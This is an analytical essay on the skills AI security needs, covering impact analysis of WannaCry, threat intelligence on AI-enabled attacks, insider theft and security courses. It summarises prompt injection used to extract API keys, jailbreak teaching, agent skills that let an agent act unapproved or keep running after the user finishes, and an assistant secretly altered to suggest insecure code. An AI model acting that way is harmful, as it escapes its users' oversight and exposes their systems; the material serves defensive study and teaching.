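Implications analysis is the study of how a technical capability could affect society. Existing scores for software flaws focus on how easily an attacker could exploit the flaws, and leave out the effects on patients, customers or voters. The analyst works out the steps between the capability and the harm, then asks how the outcome would have changed if one step had been different. Analysts use these comparisons because they can't run experiments on a whole society.

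Gekker and colleagues say that in the WannaCry attack, a single leaked capability led to global disruption because of North Korea's strategic objectives, the NHS's computer systems and the maturity of Bitcoin. Their example is only one sentence long, but other evidence makes it possible to examine each factor.

The attackers' aims determined what they did with the tool. The U.S. Department of Justice alleges that Park belonged to a government-sponsored hacking team, and the then Treasury Secretary accused North Korea of using cyberattacks to raise money in violation of sanctions. A state that wanted secrets could have used the same leaked tool to read files quietly, and hospitals might have kept working without noticing.

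The WannaCry attackers demanded $300 within three days, and Bitcoin let them collect it from victims all over the world. *On the Economic Significance of Ransomware Campaigns* (2018) identifies 238 ransom payments worth about $86,000 in total, or fewer than one for every 800 infected computers. An analyst who ranked attacks by the attackers' income would have put WannaCry near the bottom, but income is not a reliable guide to the damage an attack does.

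The weakness of the NHS's computers was partly foreseeable. Two official reviews warned the Department in July 2016 that cyberattacks could cut off access to patient records. In 2014 the government told trusts to plan to move off old software such as Windows XP. But most of the infected NHS devices ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported, and lacked the patch. Better management of internet-facing firewalls would have protected even those machines.

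The harm to patients is harder to measure. NHS England identified 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated that the true number was above 19,000. *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) used hospital records to compare infected trusts with uninfected ones, adjusting for day of the week and bank holidays. Admissions at infected hospitals fell by about 6%, and the lost work was worth £5.9 million (95% confidence interval £3.6 million to £8.2 million). Total activity across all trusts did not change significantly, so an analyst looking only at national totals would have missed the effect.

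Ghafur and colleagues found no increase in deaths in emergency departments, but they call mortality a crude measure of harm. At least 139 urgent appointments for suspected cancer were cancelled, and mortality would not measure how the delays affected those patients. Luck also limited the damage, as a security researcher activated a "kill switch" on the evening of the first day that stopped WannaCry from locking more computers. Ghafur and colleagues estimate that the lost work would have cost £35 million if every trust had been infected and affected to the same extent.

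Explaining such a chain afterwards is much easier than predicting it. Anyone could have foreseen an attack on badly maintained hospital computers, but few people could have predicted the attacker, the tool and the week. Gekker and colleagues accept that perfect prediction is impossible and aim only to improve the reasoning behind decisions.

The first step in applying the method to AI would be to build a dataset of past cyber operations and look for the missing skills that hold attackers back. Suppose a criminal gang writes convincing scam emails, but nobody in it can get from one infected computer to the rest of a company's network. A model that writes better emails would help the gang very little, while a model that can move through networks unaided would remove its main limitation. A state with plenty of skilled hackers might gain less from either, so the analyst has to consider each type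 of attacker separately.

Analysts could then model the routes from a capability to its effects and vary their assumptions to see which ones affect the result most. The findings could help evaluators choose which abilities to test first and officials choose a "red line", a level of capability that triggers a government response. Gekker and colleagues propose this programme but report no results from it.

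### People and organisations as part of the system

Technical skill is enough to recognise that an unpatched computer is vulnerable, but it takes socio-technical skill to explain why a hospital leaves it unpatched for two months after an official alert, because the reasons involve budgets, staff and authority. *AI Impacts on Cyber Security Workforces* (2026), a draft paper from the Social Cyber Institute, separates AI's technical effects on attack and defence from its effects on power and social relationships. It treats governance as only a small part of the second category, which is a reason not to assume that a good policy specialist already has socio-technical skills.

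Britain's Alan Turing Institute made an earlier attempt to bring this approach to AI and cybersecurity. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Cybersecurity* (Abbas, Michael and colleagues, 2023) looks at how users, technology and processes affect one another, and considers harm to individuals, organisations and society. It draws on a literature review and six workshops with people from universities, industry, government and non-governmental organisations. The workshops took place between January and June 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so the paper is now mainly of historical interest.

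If thieves steal a hospital's records, the security team may consider the incident over once it has fixed the vulnerability and reset the passwords. But a patient may still fear that an employer will learn of a diagnosis. The hospital may lose its patients' trust, and people elsewhere may become less willing to share information with doctors. Abbas and colleagues argue that the response has to do more than tell people to change their passwords, and should pay attention to whoever was harmed.

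The workshops' main theme was trust, and participants thought that building it would require a wider range of people to help design AI systems. They also complained that the field lacked ways of thinking that connect its technical and social parts. Abbas and colleagues recorded these opinions carefully but did not test whether wider participation makes a system more secure.

### Six months in a security operations centre

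*A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent study in which two computer science PhD students worked remotely for six months with a multinational company's security operations centre, the team that watches for attacks and investigates alerts. The students attended meetings, watched analysts over shared screens, did some of the same tasks, and worked with the intended users to build three tools based on language models. The 18 participants included the head of the centre and the company's chief information security officer.

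The first version of one tool, meant to write search queries for the company's security logs, failed. The students had given it examples from the security vendor's website and one of their own, and queries that didn't draw on their own example were poor. The tool also could not take in the details of a particular alert, so it filled in generic or invented values. Analysts found that it disrupted their work.

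The students added a separate box for pasting in logs. They also asked the analysts for examples from real investigations, but the analysts were busy and slow to provide them until the centre's director told them to contribute. After these changes, analysts used the tool more often and complained less. The solution required the director's authority as well as changes to the software.

Another tool was supposed to find computers that had stopped reporting to the vendor's monitoring platform. It wasn't much use unless the language model could fetch the data itself, but the students' original proposal to the company's AI governance team had not covered that. Development paused while the students discussed safeguards with the team. They never got approval for the extra access, and analysts kept giving the tool data by hand.

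The third tool drafted reports on the cause of an incident. It ran on the company's own machines because analysts were not allowed to put alerts into ChatGPT. One new recruit began investigations with it and said it saved a lot of time. Another participant used the tools only occasionally, for unfamiliar problems.

Hahn and colleagues credit the shared design process with turning scepticism into continued use. Their evidence is consistent with that, but they studied only one company and ran no controlled performance tests, and the people who built the tools also judged how well they were received. The study had no comparison team that received finished tools without helping to design them. Some of the improvement may have come from better examples, which a vendor could also have collected.

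### Economists, linguists and psychologists

The students in that study were computer scientists who learned to do fieldwork. Microsoft's *How to build forward-thinking cybersecurity teams for tomorrow* goes further and urges employers to hire people from other disciplines. In it, a security executive asks readers to imagine economists modelling attackers' incentives, linguists finding ways to manipulate language models through meaning, and psychologists studying how people come to trust text written by AI. The executive argues that such people will notice weaknesses that a purely technical team might miss. The article cites no study and gives no figures or cases to support its claim that some of the best defenders "come from unexpected places".

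An economist would ask who pays for a security measure and who benefits. An AI company that defends its weights against a foreign state pays for the defence, but much of the benefit goes to the public, so the company will tend to spend too little. An engineer could design an excellent defence without asking why no company would buy it. Gekker and colleagues already use this argument to justify public money for AI security, though they don't estimate the shortfall. An engineer could learn the argument without an economist on the team.

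Microsoft's red team succeeded with prompts in a rare language, which is at least one sign that linguists could help with AI security. A linguist might predict which other languages or dialects would get past a filter and explain why, but anyone who spoke the language and thought of trying it could have written the red team's prompts.

Psychologists may have the most to add, because they know how to test people. The recruit who started investigations with an AI-written report might have stopped noticing its mistakes. A psychologist could plant errors in some reports and compare how often recruits catch them with and without the tool. Hahn and colleagues did not run this experiment, but they cite an earlier study by Nyre-Yu and colleagues in which analysts made little use of a tool designed to explain an AI system's output, and became no more accurate. An engineer who tested only whether the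 explanations were correct would have missed that. The study supports testing tools on their users, but it does not directly show that teams should hire psychologists. None of these works compares the security of mixed teams with that of purely technical ones.

A security chief with one vacancy could reasonably hire an engineer, because technical depth takes years to acquire and a company can hire a lawyer or psychologist for a week when it needs one. WannaCry gives this view some support, since a patch or a well-managed firewall would have protected every infected NHS organisation. The two students' experience also gives it some support, since they learned enough fieldwork to find out what the analysts needed.

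A team that relies on occasional advice has to recognise in time that it needs advice. Hahn and colleagues' students learned what permission their second tool required only after they had started building it. NHS Digital's alerts gave the right technical advice two months early, but nobody was responsible for making sure that hospitals followed it. The Social Cyber Institute found comprehensive workforce data scarce in the United States, Britain and Australia, so such data can't settle the argument either. A small team probably does best to hire engineers first, provided that one of them is responsible for asking, before anyone builds anything, who will use the system and whose permission it needs. A government department that writes rules for a whole industry faces such questions every day, so it has a much stronger case for permanent specialists.

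## What intelligence skills does AI security need?

Security teams can't expect attackers to answer questions truthfully, so they have to work from the traces attackers leave, reports from victims and other companies, and occasional government warnings. Anthropic's Threat Intelligence team investigates real cases of misuse and uses them to improve the company's defences, according to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025).

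### Judging sources

An analyst who receives a claim asks how the source could know it and what the source would gain from being believed. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers attacks the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Several involved suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and threatens to publish it. Anthropic states as fact that the criminals took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, but says only that they claimed to control electric-car chargers in the homes of an energy company's customers. Extortionists profit from exaggeration, so the energy company's analyst should have an engineer try the attack on a test charger before anyone decides whether to pay.

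Anthropic's own claims need the same treatment. The company can read what attackers typed into Claude, so it has first-hand evidence of that part of an operation. In a separate study, Anthropic examined 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. About 67% of them had used AI to write malware, according to *Anthropic’s first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, a commentary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The firm cautions that Anthropic sees only the misuse of its own models, and that more sophisticated attackers may choose other models to avoid its monitoring. The sample also leaves out everyone Anthropic failed to catch, so the study doesn't show that two-thirds of all hackers who use AI write malware with it.

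Anthropic also reports that it found no malicious cyber activity on its most capable models, and says that safeguards greatly reduce the models' ability to do harm. That may be true, but the company has a commercial interest in saying so, and it would also have found nothing if it had failed to detect misuse.

### Stating confidence

Analysts rarely have proof, so they have to tell readers how sure they are. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) describes a "likely" scam from Cambodia, comment spam "apparently" from the Philippines, and influence attempts "potentially linked" with Russia and Iran. These qualifiers are more honest than flat statements, but a reader can't tell whether "likely" is stronger than "apparently", or whether either means 60% or 90%.

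An analyst should express likelihood as a number or a range, and say separately how good the evidence is. Suppose an AI company will cut off a paying customer only if it is at least 80% sure that the customer is a front for a foreign intelligence service. If the analyst says only that this is "likely," the company can't tell whether its threshold has been met. The quality of the evidence matters too, because a 70% estimate based on one anonymous tip could change tomorrow, while one based on months of logs probably won't. If the analyst keeps a record of these estimates, a manager can later check whether the 70% judgments came true about 70% of the time.

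The Express Tribune reported that Anthropic expressed "high confidence" in November 2025 that a Chinese state-backed group had used Claude in a hacking campaign against about 30 organisations. Beijing denied any involvement, but the denial is weak evidence because a government would issue it whether or not it was guilty. Without Anthropic's logs, outsiders can't check the basis for its confidence.

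### Attributing an attack

Investigators used to treat an attack's sophistication as a clue to who was behind it, because only well-funded states could run complex operations against many victims at once. Anthropic now considers that clue unreliable. In its cases, a lone political activist, criminals and a state espionage operator all sustained campaigns that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier.

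Clues to who is behind an attack include language, working methods and choice of victims. Anthropic labels one group GTG-20006 (Generative Threat Group) and judges it consistent with Russian state espionage. One operator speaks Russian, but that is weak evidence, because Russian-speaking criminals also appear in the same report. The targets are stronger evidence, since they include Ukrainian officials, European embassies and makers of drone parts. The group also spent several days working out how a stolen drone vision system was built. A criminal might sell such material, but a state at war with Ukraine has a more obvious use for it. Anthropic also says its findings agree with public reporting that ties the group to Midnight Blizzard, a known Russian hacking operation.

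GTG-10007 is harder to classify. Its operators spoke Chinese and probably lived in Changsha. Two were undergraduates, one of whom was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at a Chinese security company. The group's software automatically collected foreign military documents of the kind a state intelligence service would want. But the operators' hands-on break-ins hit only victims inside China, which is odd for a state seeking foreign secrets. An analyst could list the rival explanations, such as a state contractor, students building a portfolio or ordinary criminals, and look for evidence against each. Anthropic calls the operation espionage but names no government agency behind it.

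Attackers can also hide behind someone else's account. An API key is a credential that lets a program use a model, with usage billed to the key's owner. The lone activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, so an investigator who relied only on the account name would have accused one of the victims.

### Tracking a group over time

A label such as GTG-20006 lets analysts connect incidents months apart before they know who is responsible. They then have to decide which features to track. Security products often recognise malware by its signature, a pattern that identifies a known malicious file. GTG-20006 used AI agents to check whether security products had detected its tools and to rebuild the detected ones, so signatures of the old files would soon be useless. The group could less easily change methods such as tricking diplomats into approving a login on the attacker's device,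 and its interest in Ukraine and drones hardly changed.

Tracking also shows when a banned group comes back. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) describes a probably Russian influence operation that returned to ChatGPT and used it to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that attackers may use different models at different stages of an operation. Each company may therefore see only part of the operation, and analysts have to share their findings to see the rest.

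### Counter-espionage

Counter-espionage specialists start with what an adversary wants and work back to the people and systems that could provide it. One Russian-speaking criminal, GTG-50020, wanted access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. The criminal targeted the AI industry's suppliers and used prompt injection to make one vendor's testing system reveal its API keys. Similar attacks on about 30 AI companies followed within roughly four days. Every attempt to reach the unreleased model failed, but the case suggests that a counter-espionage specialist should list every outside tester and vendor with early access and find out how well each protects that access.

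Staff are exposed when they travel. GTG-20006 broke into at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels, then matched guest records with data from people's devices to pick targets. A specialist at an AI company might forbid staff to use hotel Wi-Fi on work laptops, or give them a spare laptop that holds nothing sensitive.

Some adversaries are paying customers. Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that Anthropic has accused Chinese AI firms of trying to extract and copy Claude's capabilities. To catch such copying, a company has to distinguish it from ordinary heavy use. Analysts might look for hundreds of accounts that share payment details and divide one long list of questions among them. A machine learning specialist could then judge whether the answers would help train a rival model.

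### The engineer who copied Google's files

Managing insider risk means limiting the harm that people with legitimate access can do. The best-documented AI case involves Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019. According to the trial evidence summarised in the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he uploaded more than 2,000 confidential pages to his personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The pages described the chips and software that Google uses to train large models. Around June 2022 he was discussing a job as chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, and by early 2023 he was setting up his own company in China. He downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned.

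In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires proof that he intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions in August for lack of that proof but let the theft convictions stand (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). In September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026). Ding is appealing, and the State Department has since sanctioned his business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

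The judge's reasoning is useful to analysts. Ding had dealt with Chinese state bodies in November 2023, but Chhabria called it "too great a leap" to infer from this that he had meant to benefit them the previous spring, Courthouse News reported. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes the ruling, which found that the evidence merely suggested a later wish "to make money off the Chinese government". Once analysts suspect a spy, they can easily misread earlier events in light of later ones. A dated timeline makes this mistake easier to see. An employer doesn't need a jury's level of proof to suspend someone's access, but it should know which part of its suspicion is inference.

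The case also shows that a thief does not have to be skilled. Chhabria described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, but the uploads went on for almost a year. Google detected and reported the theft, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*, but only after the material had been taken. An alert on large uploads to personal accounts might have stopped Ding early, whoever he meant to benefit.

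Gekker and colleagues, writing before the ruling, cite the case as a theft for the benefit of China and as a reason for deeper background checks. Even a thorough check when Google hired Ding in 2019 would probably have missed a plan that prosecutors say began three years later. Gekker and colleagues also propose repeating the checks periodically, which fits the case better because a later reviewer could have asked about his second job. Hiring checks are more useful against another threat they describe, in which North Korean operatives get American IT jobs with stolen identities and AI-generated photographs. For example, an employer can ask a new recruit to collect a laptop in person.

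Vetting mostly flags innocent people, because spies are rare. Suppose two of a laboratory's 2,000 staff spy for a foreign state. If a check flags 90% of spies and 5% of everyone else, it will flag about 100 innocent people and, on average, fewer than two spies. A flag is therefore a reason to investigate someone further, but not to dismiss them.

### What governments and large firms can see

No single company sees enough attacks to know which are common. Gekker and colleagues argue that the people who write security standards have the same problem. Researchers working in the open see only a fraction of real attacks, particularly those on targets as valuable as the leading AI companies. Government agencies and large firms see attack volumes and techniques that most researchers never encounter, so Gekker and colleagues want standards bodies to use intelligence from these organizations when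 deciding which protections matter most.

The hotel Wi-Fi attack is a good example. Anthropic saw it through its own models, and Microsoft published a report on the method in July 2026. A committee that relied on academic papers might have written detailed rules about strange prompts and nothing about business travel. For most decisions, the committee would need only a ranked list of the methods attackers use against AI companies, not the raw intelligence, which could reveal how an agency got it.

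The experts on Gekker and colleagues' panel gave intelligence sharing with AI companies an average importance score of 46.75 on a scale from −10 to 100, the second-highest score. Government background checks for sensitive staff averaged 24.20. The votes can be worked out from the published averages and spreads. Eleven of the twelve people who rated intelligence sharing gave it 4 or 5 out of 5. Of those who rated background checks, a fifth gave a 5 and another fifth gave a 2. Background checks still scored higher than intelligence sharing on cost-effectiveness, by 0.48 to 0.14, once effort and existing work were counted.

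The Next Web reports that the White House has committed to share intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. That intelligence has to arrive quickly to be useful. GTG-50020 reused one successful method against about 30 companies, so a warning from the first victim could have helped the others only if it had reached them within hours or days.

### What clearances cost

Much of what governments know is classified, and only people with a security clearance may read it. An American clearance investigation goes far beyond the usual commercial background check of criminal records and past jobs. Investigators look at a person's finances, foreign contacts and travel, drug use, mental health treatment and social media, and may use a polygraph. They want to know whether someone could bribe, blackmail or recruit the applicant.

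The Institute for Law & AI reports that a Secret clearance typically takes several months, and a Top Secret clearance with access to the most sensitive intelligence can take six months to more than a year. Starting the process during an attack would therefore be too late. Clearance rules on drug use may also discourage or disqualify people from places such as Silicon Valley, where drug use is more common.

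Citizenship is a bigger obstacle. Only American citizens can get these clearances, and a significant share of the AI experts in the United States are not citizens. A cleared manager might learn that a foreign service is exploiting a weakness in a system, but be unable to tell the non-citizen engineer who built it why the fix is urgent. Governments can avoid part of this problem by removing the secret details and passing on the technical warning.

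The Institute for Law & AI proposes hiring more investigators, using interim clearances more widely, having agencies accept each other's clearances and making the rules on past drug use more flexible. Members of its proposed reserve corps would already have clearances when a crisis began. These reforms would shorten the wait for citizens but do little for non-citizens. Gekker and colleagues suggest that investigators use parts of the clearance process, such as checks for links to foreign intelligence, without issuing a formal clearance. That might let a company vet non-citizens for work on its own secrets, though it would not entitle them to read government secrets.

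### Secrecy and open research

Even when everyone has the right clearance, secrecy keeps other people from checking or using the information. Anthropic publishes technical traces of attacks, such as the internet addresses attackers used, so other companies can search their own records for them. But attackers can also learn from what is published what defenders have noticed, and a group like GTG-20006 can quickly rebuild its tools. It makes sense to warn likely victims privately first and publish later, once the details are less useful to attackers.

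Research results are a harder case. Gekker and colleagues want standards to protect training methods, new model designs and evaluation results as well as model weights, because a rival could use them. But if a company keeps its evaluation results secret, outside researchers can't judge whether its models are dangerous or whether its tests are any good. The company could compromise by publishing the test method and the overall result, but withholding the exact instructions that made a model do something harmful.

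Gekker and colleagues' own caveats support much of the doubt about whether intelligence methods suit private laboratories. Some parts of the clearance process do not transfer to unclassified private work. Overly strict personnel rules can slow research, drive away talented people and leave a laboratory dependent on a few individuals. Conditions were also different in older partnerships between government and industry, where the government was usually the main developer of the technology and could build security in from the start.

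Questions about foreign contacts also fall hardest on immigrants, on whom American AI research depends heavily. An employer that collects records of its staff's debts and medical histories gains power over them, and those records would be very useful to the foreign service that the vetting is meant to stop. The benefits of vetting are also uncertain. Gekker and colleagues base their case for it on incidents and do not measure how many thefts it prevents. In Ding's case, a limit on uploads would probably have done more than vetting to prevent the theft.

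These objections are strong against vetting an entire laboratory as if it were an intelligence agency, but weak against teaching analysts to judge sources, state their confidence or keep a timeline, none of which requires a clearance or an employee's medical records. Deep vetting is easier to justify for the few people who could steal a model. Gekker and colleagues cite earlier RAND advice to reduce the number of people with access to sensitive systems, and doing that first makes vetting cheaper. A laboratory that cuts the number of people who can copy its weights from 500 to 20 need investigate only those 20, and the other 480 can travel and publish with far fewer restrictions.

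## How is AI security taught?

People who guard model weights, or track the groups that want to steal them, have usually trained in security or machine learning and learned the rest at work. Until recently they had few courses to choose from. *Cybersecurity education in the AI era* (Geller, 2026) describes AI security as a popular new university subject that is still less widely taught than ordinary cybersecurity. Many of the shorter courses teach machine learning to security specialists or security to machine learning specialists.

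### Two bootcamps in opposite directions

The AI Security Bootcamp teaches AI to people who already know security. Its second run, planned for Singapore in April 2026, offered 10 to 12 experienced security professionals a week of lectures, demonstrations and exercises. On the first day they would write a threat model for an AI system that they would attack and defend later in the week. The following days would cover fooling image classifiers, extracting model weights, jailbreaks, prompt injection, breaking out of the software that isolates programs on AI chips, and the security of data centres, and the last day would cover controlling AI systems and governing hardware. Participants did not need experience with machine learning software, because the organisers supplied preparatory work. The organisers paid for teaching and accommodation, and chose participants through a written application,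 a short work exercise and an interview.

*Apply to the AI Security Bootcamp* invited AI safety researchers and engineers who were new to security to the bootcamp's first run, four weeks in London in August 2025. They would start with cryptography and networks, move on to the infrastructure that runs AI, and then study attacks on machine learning. In the last week, each would complete a project with a mentor, such as reproducing a famous cyberattack in a controlled setting. The seven-day version is easier to fit around a job, but its timetable includes no mentored project.

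AI Security Forum's *Cybersecurity Bootcamp for AI Security* also trains newcomers to security. It lasts two to six weeks and is free, including meals. Applicants need no security background, though the organisers expect most of them to be comfortable with coding, basic networking or a command line.

### Courses, degrees and doctorates

Employees who can't leave work for weeks can take a short professional course. *SEC411*, a two-day course from the security training company SANS, assumes general cybersecurity knowledge but no experience of AI. Its more than 14 hours of teaching and three lab exercises cover how language models work, how to attack them with prompts, and how to limit what agents can do. EDUCAUSE's *Applied AI Security for Higher Ed Professionals* is shorter, with four 90-minute sessions in May 2026 for university security staff. Participants attacked language models on a practice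 network. In the last session, according to EDUCAUSE, they searched system logs for traces of those attacks, which is closer to a defender's daily work.

American universities are adding undergraduate and graduate classes and professional certificates in AI cybersecurity, Geller reported in October 2026 in *As frontier models go rogue, colleges beef up AI cybersecurity education*. *A Generative Security Application Engineering Curriculum* (2025) describes one university course in four parts. Students learn to use language models, build simple applications with them, break into a set of vulnerable applications, and then try using models for security work. The last part uses tasks whose correct answers the teacher already knows, so students can see when a model's plausible answer is wrong.

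The US government funds some of this training through CyberCorps scholarships, which pay students' tuition in exchange for government service. The Trump administration has changed the scheme to include training in AI, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *Adapting CyberCorps SFS to AI Threats Is Key for the Future* (2026).

Britain has funded doctorates in AI security. The government launched the Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR) in November 2024, according to Plexal's *A public-private partnership dedicated to advancing AI security for UK national security*. LASR's partners include universities, the Alan Turing Institute and GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. The University of Oxford's *Oxford University to Lead AI Security Research Through New National Laboratory Partnership* puts the government funding at £8.22 million and describes a first cohort of ten doctoral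 students, supported by the departments of computer science, engineering, mathematics, physics and statistics. In spring 2026 LASR listed no doctoral vacancies.

The University of Oxford offers a separate scholarship for a doctorate in the security of AI systems. It pays at least £20,780 a year for three and a half years, or £72,730 in total, and covers tuition fees at the rate for British students.

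LASR Labs, a separate organisation with a similar name, offers a much shorter introduction to research. *LASR Labs Summer 2026 applications are open* describes a 13-week programme in which teams of three or four write an academic-style paper with a supervisor.

| Route | Entrant | Length | Main content | Cost to the student | Final task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Bootcamp, 2026 | Experienced security professional | 7 days | Attacks on models and the systems that run them | Free, with accommodation | None listed |
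| Cybersecurity Bootcamp for AI Security | Newcomer to security | 2–6 weeks | Defences against skilled intruders | Free, with meals | None listed, but laboratory work every day |
| SEC411 | Security professional new to AI | 2 days, plus four months' access | Attacks on language models, and defences | No price in the brochure | None listed, but three laboratory exercises |
| LASR Labs | Applicant for technical AI safety work | 13 weeks | Supervised research | None, and pays £11,000 | Research paper |
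| Oxford scholarship | Strong computing or mathematics student | 3.5 years | Original research | None at the British rate, and pays at least £20,780 a year | Doctoral thesis |

### A two-week syllabus

Each day of the Cybersecurity Bootcamp for AI Security covers one weakness and a control that removes or limits it. In AI Security Forum's typical timetable, the day starts at nine with a lecture, usually about a past incident. Participants then work in pairs to build the control from ten until six, with an hour for lunch. This gives them seven hours of practice a day, or 70 in two weeks.

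In the first incident, from 2013, intruders used a heating contractor's login to break into Target, an American retailer, and steal payment card data. Participants learn to draw an attack tree. They could write "copy the model weights" at the top, then add a branch for each way to do it, such as stealing an engineer's password or bribing a technician. Each branch divides into smaller steps. The exercise teaches them to look for the easiest route to the goal, which may run through a supplier they hadn't considered.

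On the second day they study Stuxnet, malicious software that damaged Iranian centrifuges while showing their operators normal readings. A compromised machine can give false reports about its own condition, so those reports can't be used to establish that it is safe. The control is remote attestation, in which a special chip records the software that the machine loads as it starts and signs the record with a secret key. Another computer checks the signature and compares the record with the expected one before sending the machine anything valuable. An AI company could use this to keep its weights off a server that someone has tampered with.

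The rest of the first week covers encrypting weights while a chip is using them, stopping programs on shared hardware from leaking data to each other, and checking that nobody has altered software on its way to the user. In the second week, participants assume an intruder has already got in. They build systems that check every request, including those from inside the network, and divide the network into small compartments, using the example of NotPetya, malware that spread rapidly through companies in 2017. They also tie credentials to particular devices, so that stolen ones won't work elsewhere, and combine several ways of detecting an attack.

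Participants learn more about what it takes to run a control by building one than from a lecture. The historical examples can make a control look decisive if the teacher picks an incident because that control would have stopped it, even though the attackers might have found another way in. Attack trees help to correct this impression. The published outline also has no day on prompt injection or jailbreaks, which matters less for AI researchers, who may already know how models misbehave, than for someone new to both fields.

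### An exercise in granting permission

Wen, Chinn and Bai (2026), in *An Experience Report on Teaching Students to Evaluate AI Agent Skills*, describe a classroom exercise about the ordinary problem of an agent with too much authority. Students at the University of Washington Tacoma had to decide whether to install a "skill", an add-on for an AI agent. A skill contains written instructions, settings and sometimes a small program called a script, and it stays active until the user removes it.

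One of the three skills was advertised as a way to avoid repeatedly approving routine jobs, such as formatting files and light cleanup. Students first identified its parts and purpose, then read its script, which only looked for common maintenance files and printed a suggested plan. The danger came from a setting that let the agent act without asking, and from instructions to treat related follow-up actions as already approved, which left the agent to decide what counted as related. A student might reason that the agent could mistake a folder of old coursework for clutter and delete it.

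Next, the students wrote down whether to approve the skill, require changes or reject it. A sensible change here would be to list every action the agent may take without permission. The students then ran a scanner, a program that searches skills for known risks, and used its finding to revise their answers before discussing them in groups. Writing down an answer first stopped them from simply copying the scanner. Even so, some students only reported what the scanner had found, while others used the finding to question their own reasoning.

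The other two skills also had harmless scripts. One wrote assignment reminders into its own instructions, where they could change how the agent behaved in later sessions, and the other kept the agent running after the user had finished. The teachers noticed that students who found nothing wrong with a script tended to conclude the whole skill was safe. These students had already taken a cybersecurity course and knew how to review code, and the exercise taught them to ask what they were allowing the agent to do.

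A wider choice of skills would make the exercise harder to game. "Require changes" is a reasonable answer for all three skills, so a student could do well by always giving it. Adding a safe skill and one with no acceptable fix would test whether students can recognise when to approve a skill and when to reject it. Four of the 11 students who answered the survey asked for harder or more varied examples.

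### What students learned

Wen and colleagues asked students how confident they were before and after the exercise. Of the 22 students in the two classes, 11 answered both surveys. On a five-point scale, their average agreement rose from 2.7 to 4.2 that they could apply an inspection procedure to a skill, and from 3.3 to 4.4 that they could decide what should happen before installation. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this is evidence of confidence rather than ability. They did not collect the worksheets, which would have shown whether the students' recommendations improved.

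*Toward Experiential Security and Privacy Training for AI Practitioners* describes two evening programmes that Nazari, Chan-Tin and colleagues ran from Loyola University Chicago for people who work with AI, and in which they tested participants' knowledge. The first had 12 fortnightly workshops from May to October 2024, and the second covered the same main topics in six weekly workshops in January and February 2025. Each workshop combined an hour of talks with an hour in the laboratory. In one laboratory session, participants altered inputs to fool a model whose inner workings they could see, measured how well the attack worked, and then trained the model to resist it.

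Five of the 26 people who enrolled in the first programme finished, as did 11 of the 30 in the second. The paper's abstract gives a total of 78 participants, which does not match these figures. In the second programme, the average score on 15 questions about AI security rose from 20% to 56%.

The apparent gain is large, but only five of the 19 people who took the first test took the second. They got 3, 6, 7, 12 and 14 questions right on the second test. People who stay to the end of a course may have known more at the start, and the paper does not match each person's two scores. The published averages are even consistent with those five getting exactly the same scores on both tests, if the other 14 people got about one question right each on the first. It is more likely that the five learned something, but these figures can't show how much.

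Nazari and colleagues also conclude that the short programme taught as well as the long one, but only two people in the long programme took the final test. Each answered 24 of 30 questions correctly, and the paper reports no earlier scores for them. The short programme had a higher completion rate, 37% against 19%. With so few people, that difference could be due to chance, or it could be due to the recorded lectures, which only the short programme used.

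Nazari and colleagues report that some participants did not know how to unzip a file, so they were not ready for exercises in attacking models. The five who took the final survey rated the lectures 3.2 out of 5 on average and the clarity of the lab assignments 2.8. One complained of having to pay for enough computing power to do the work. Nazari and colleagues suggest a preparatory module or a test of basic skills before the course.

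*Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* recorded the attitudes of 15 Carnegie Mellon University students who tried two 15-minute challenges. All had volunteered for a study aimed at security or capture-the-flag (CTF) enthusiasts. They first fed sentences to a bakery's product classifier until it became confident about six test cases, then fed a bakery chatbot misleading examples until it mistook the best-selling cookie for something else. Afterwards, students were more positive about such challenges as a way to learn machine learning and more likely to see a link between machine learning and security. Their interest in machine learning, already high, did not change. The study did not test whether students could protect a chatbot from poisoned data.

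A better test of a security course is what students do when nobody has told them to look for a problem. *Aware but Unprepared* (2025) describes such a test. The instructor gives students programming tasks and an AI assistant, without revealing that someone has altered the assistant to recommend insecure code. In one task, students write a function that runs commands on a Linux computer, and the assistant suggests a setting that could let an attacker add their own commands. Students can reject or correct the suggestion, and their submitted code shows whether they did. They then receive a report on the results. The same method could test a bootcamp by comparing people who have taken it with applicants still waiting for a place.

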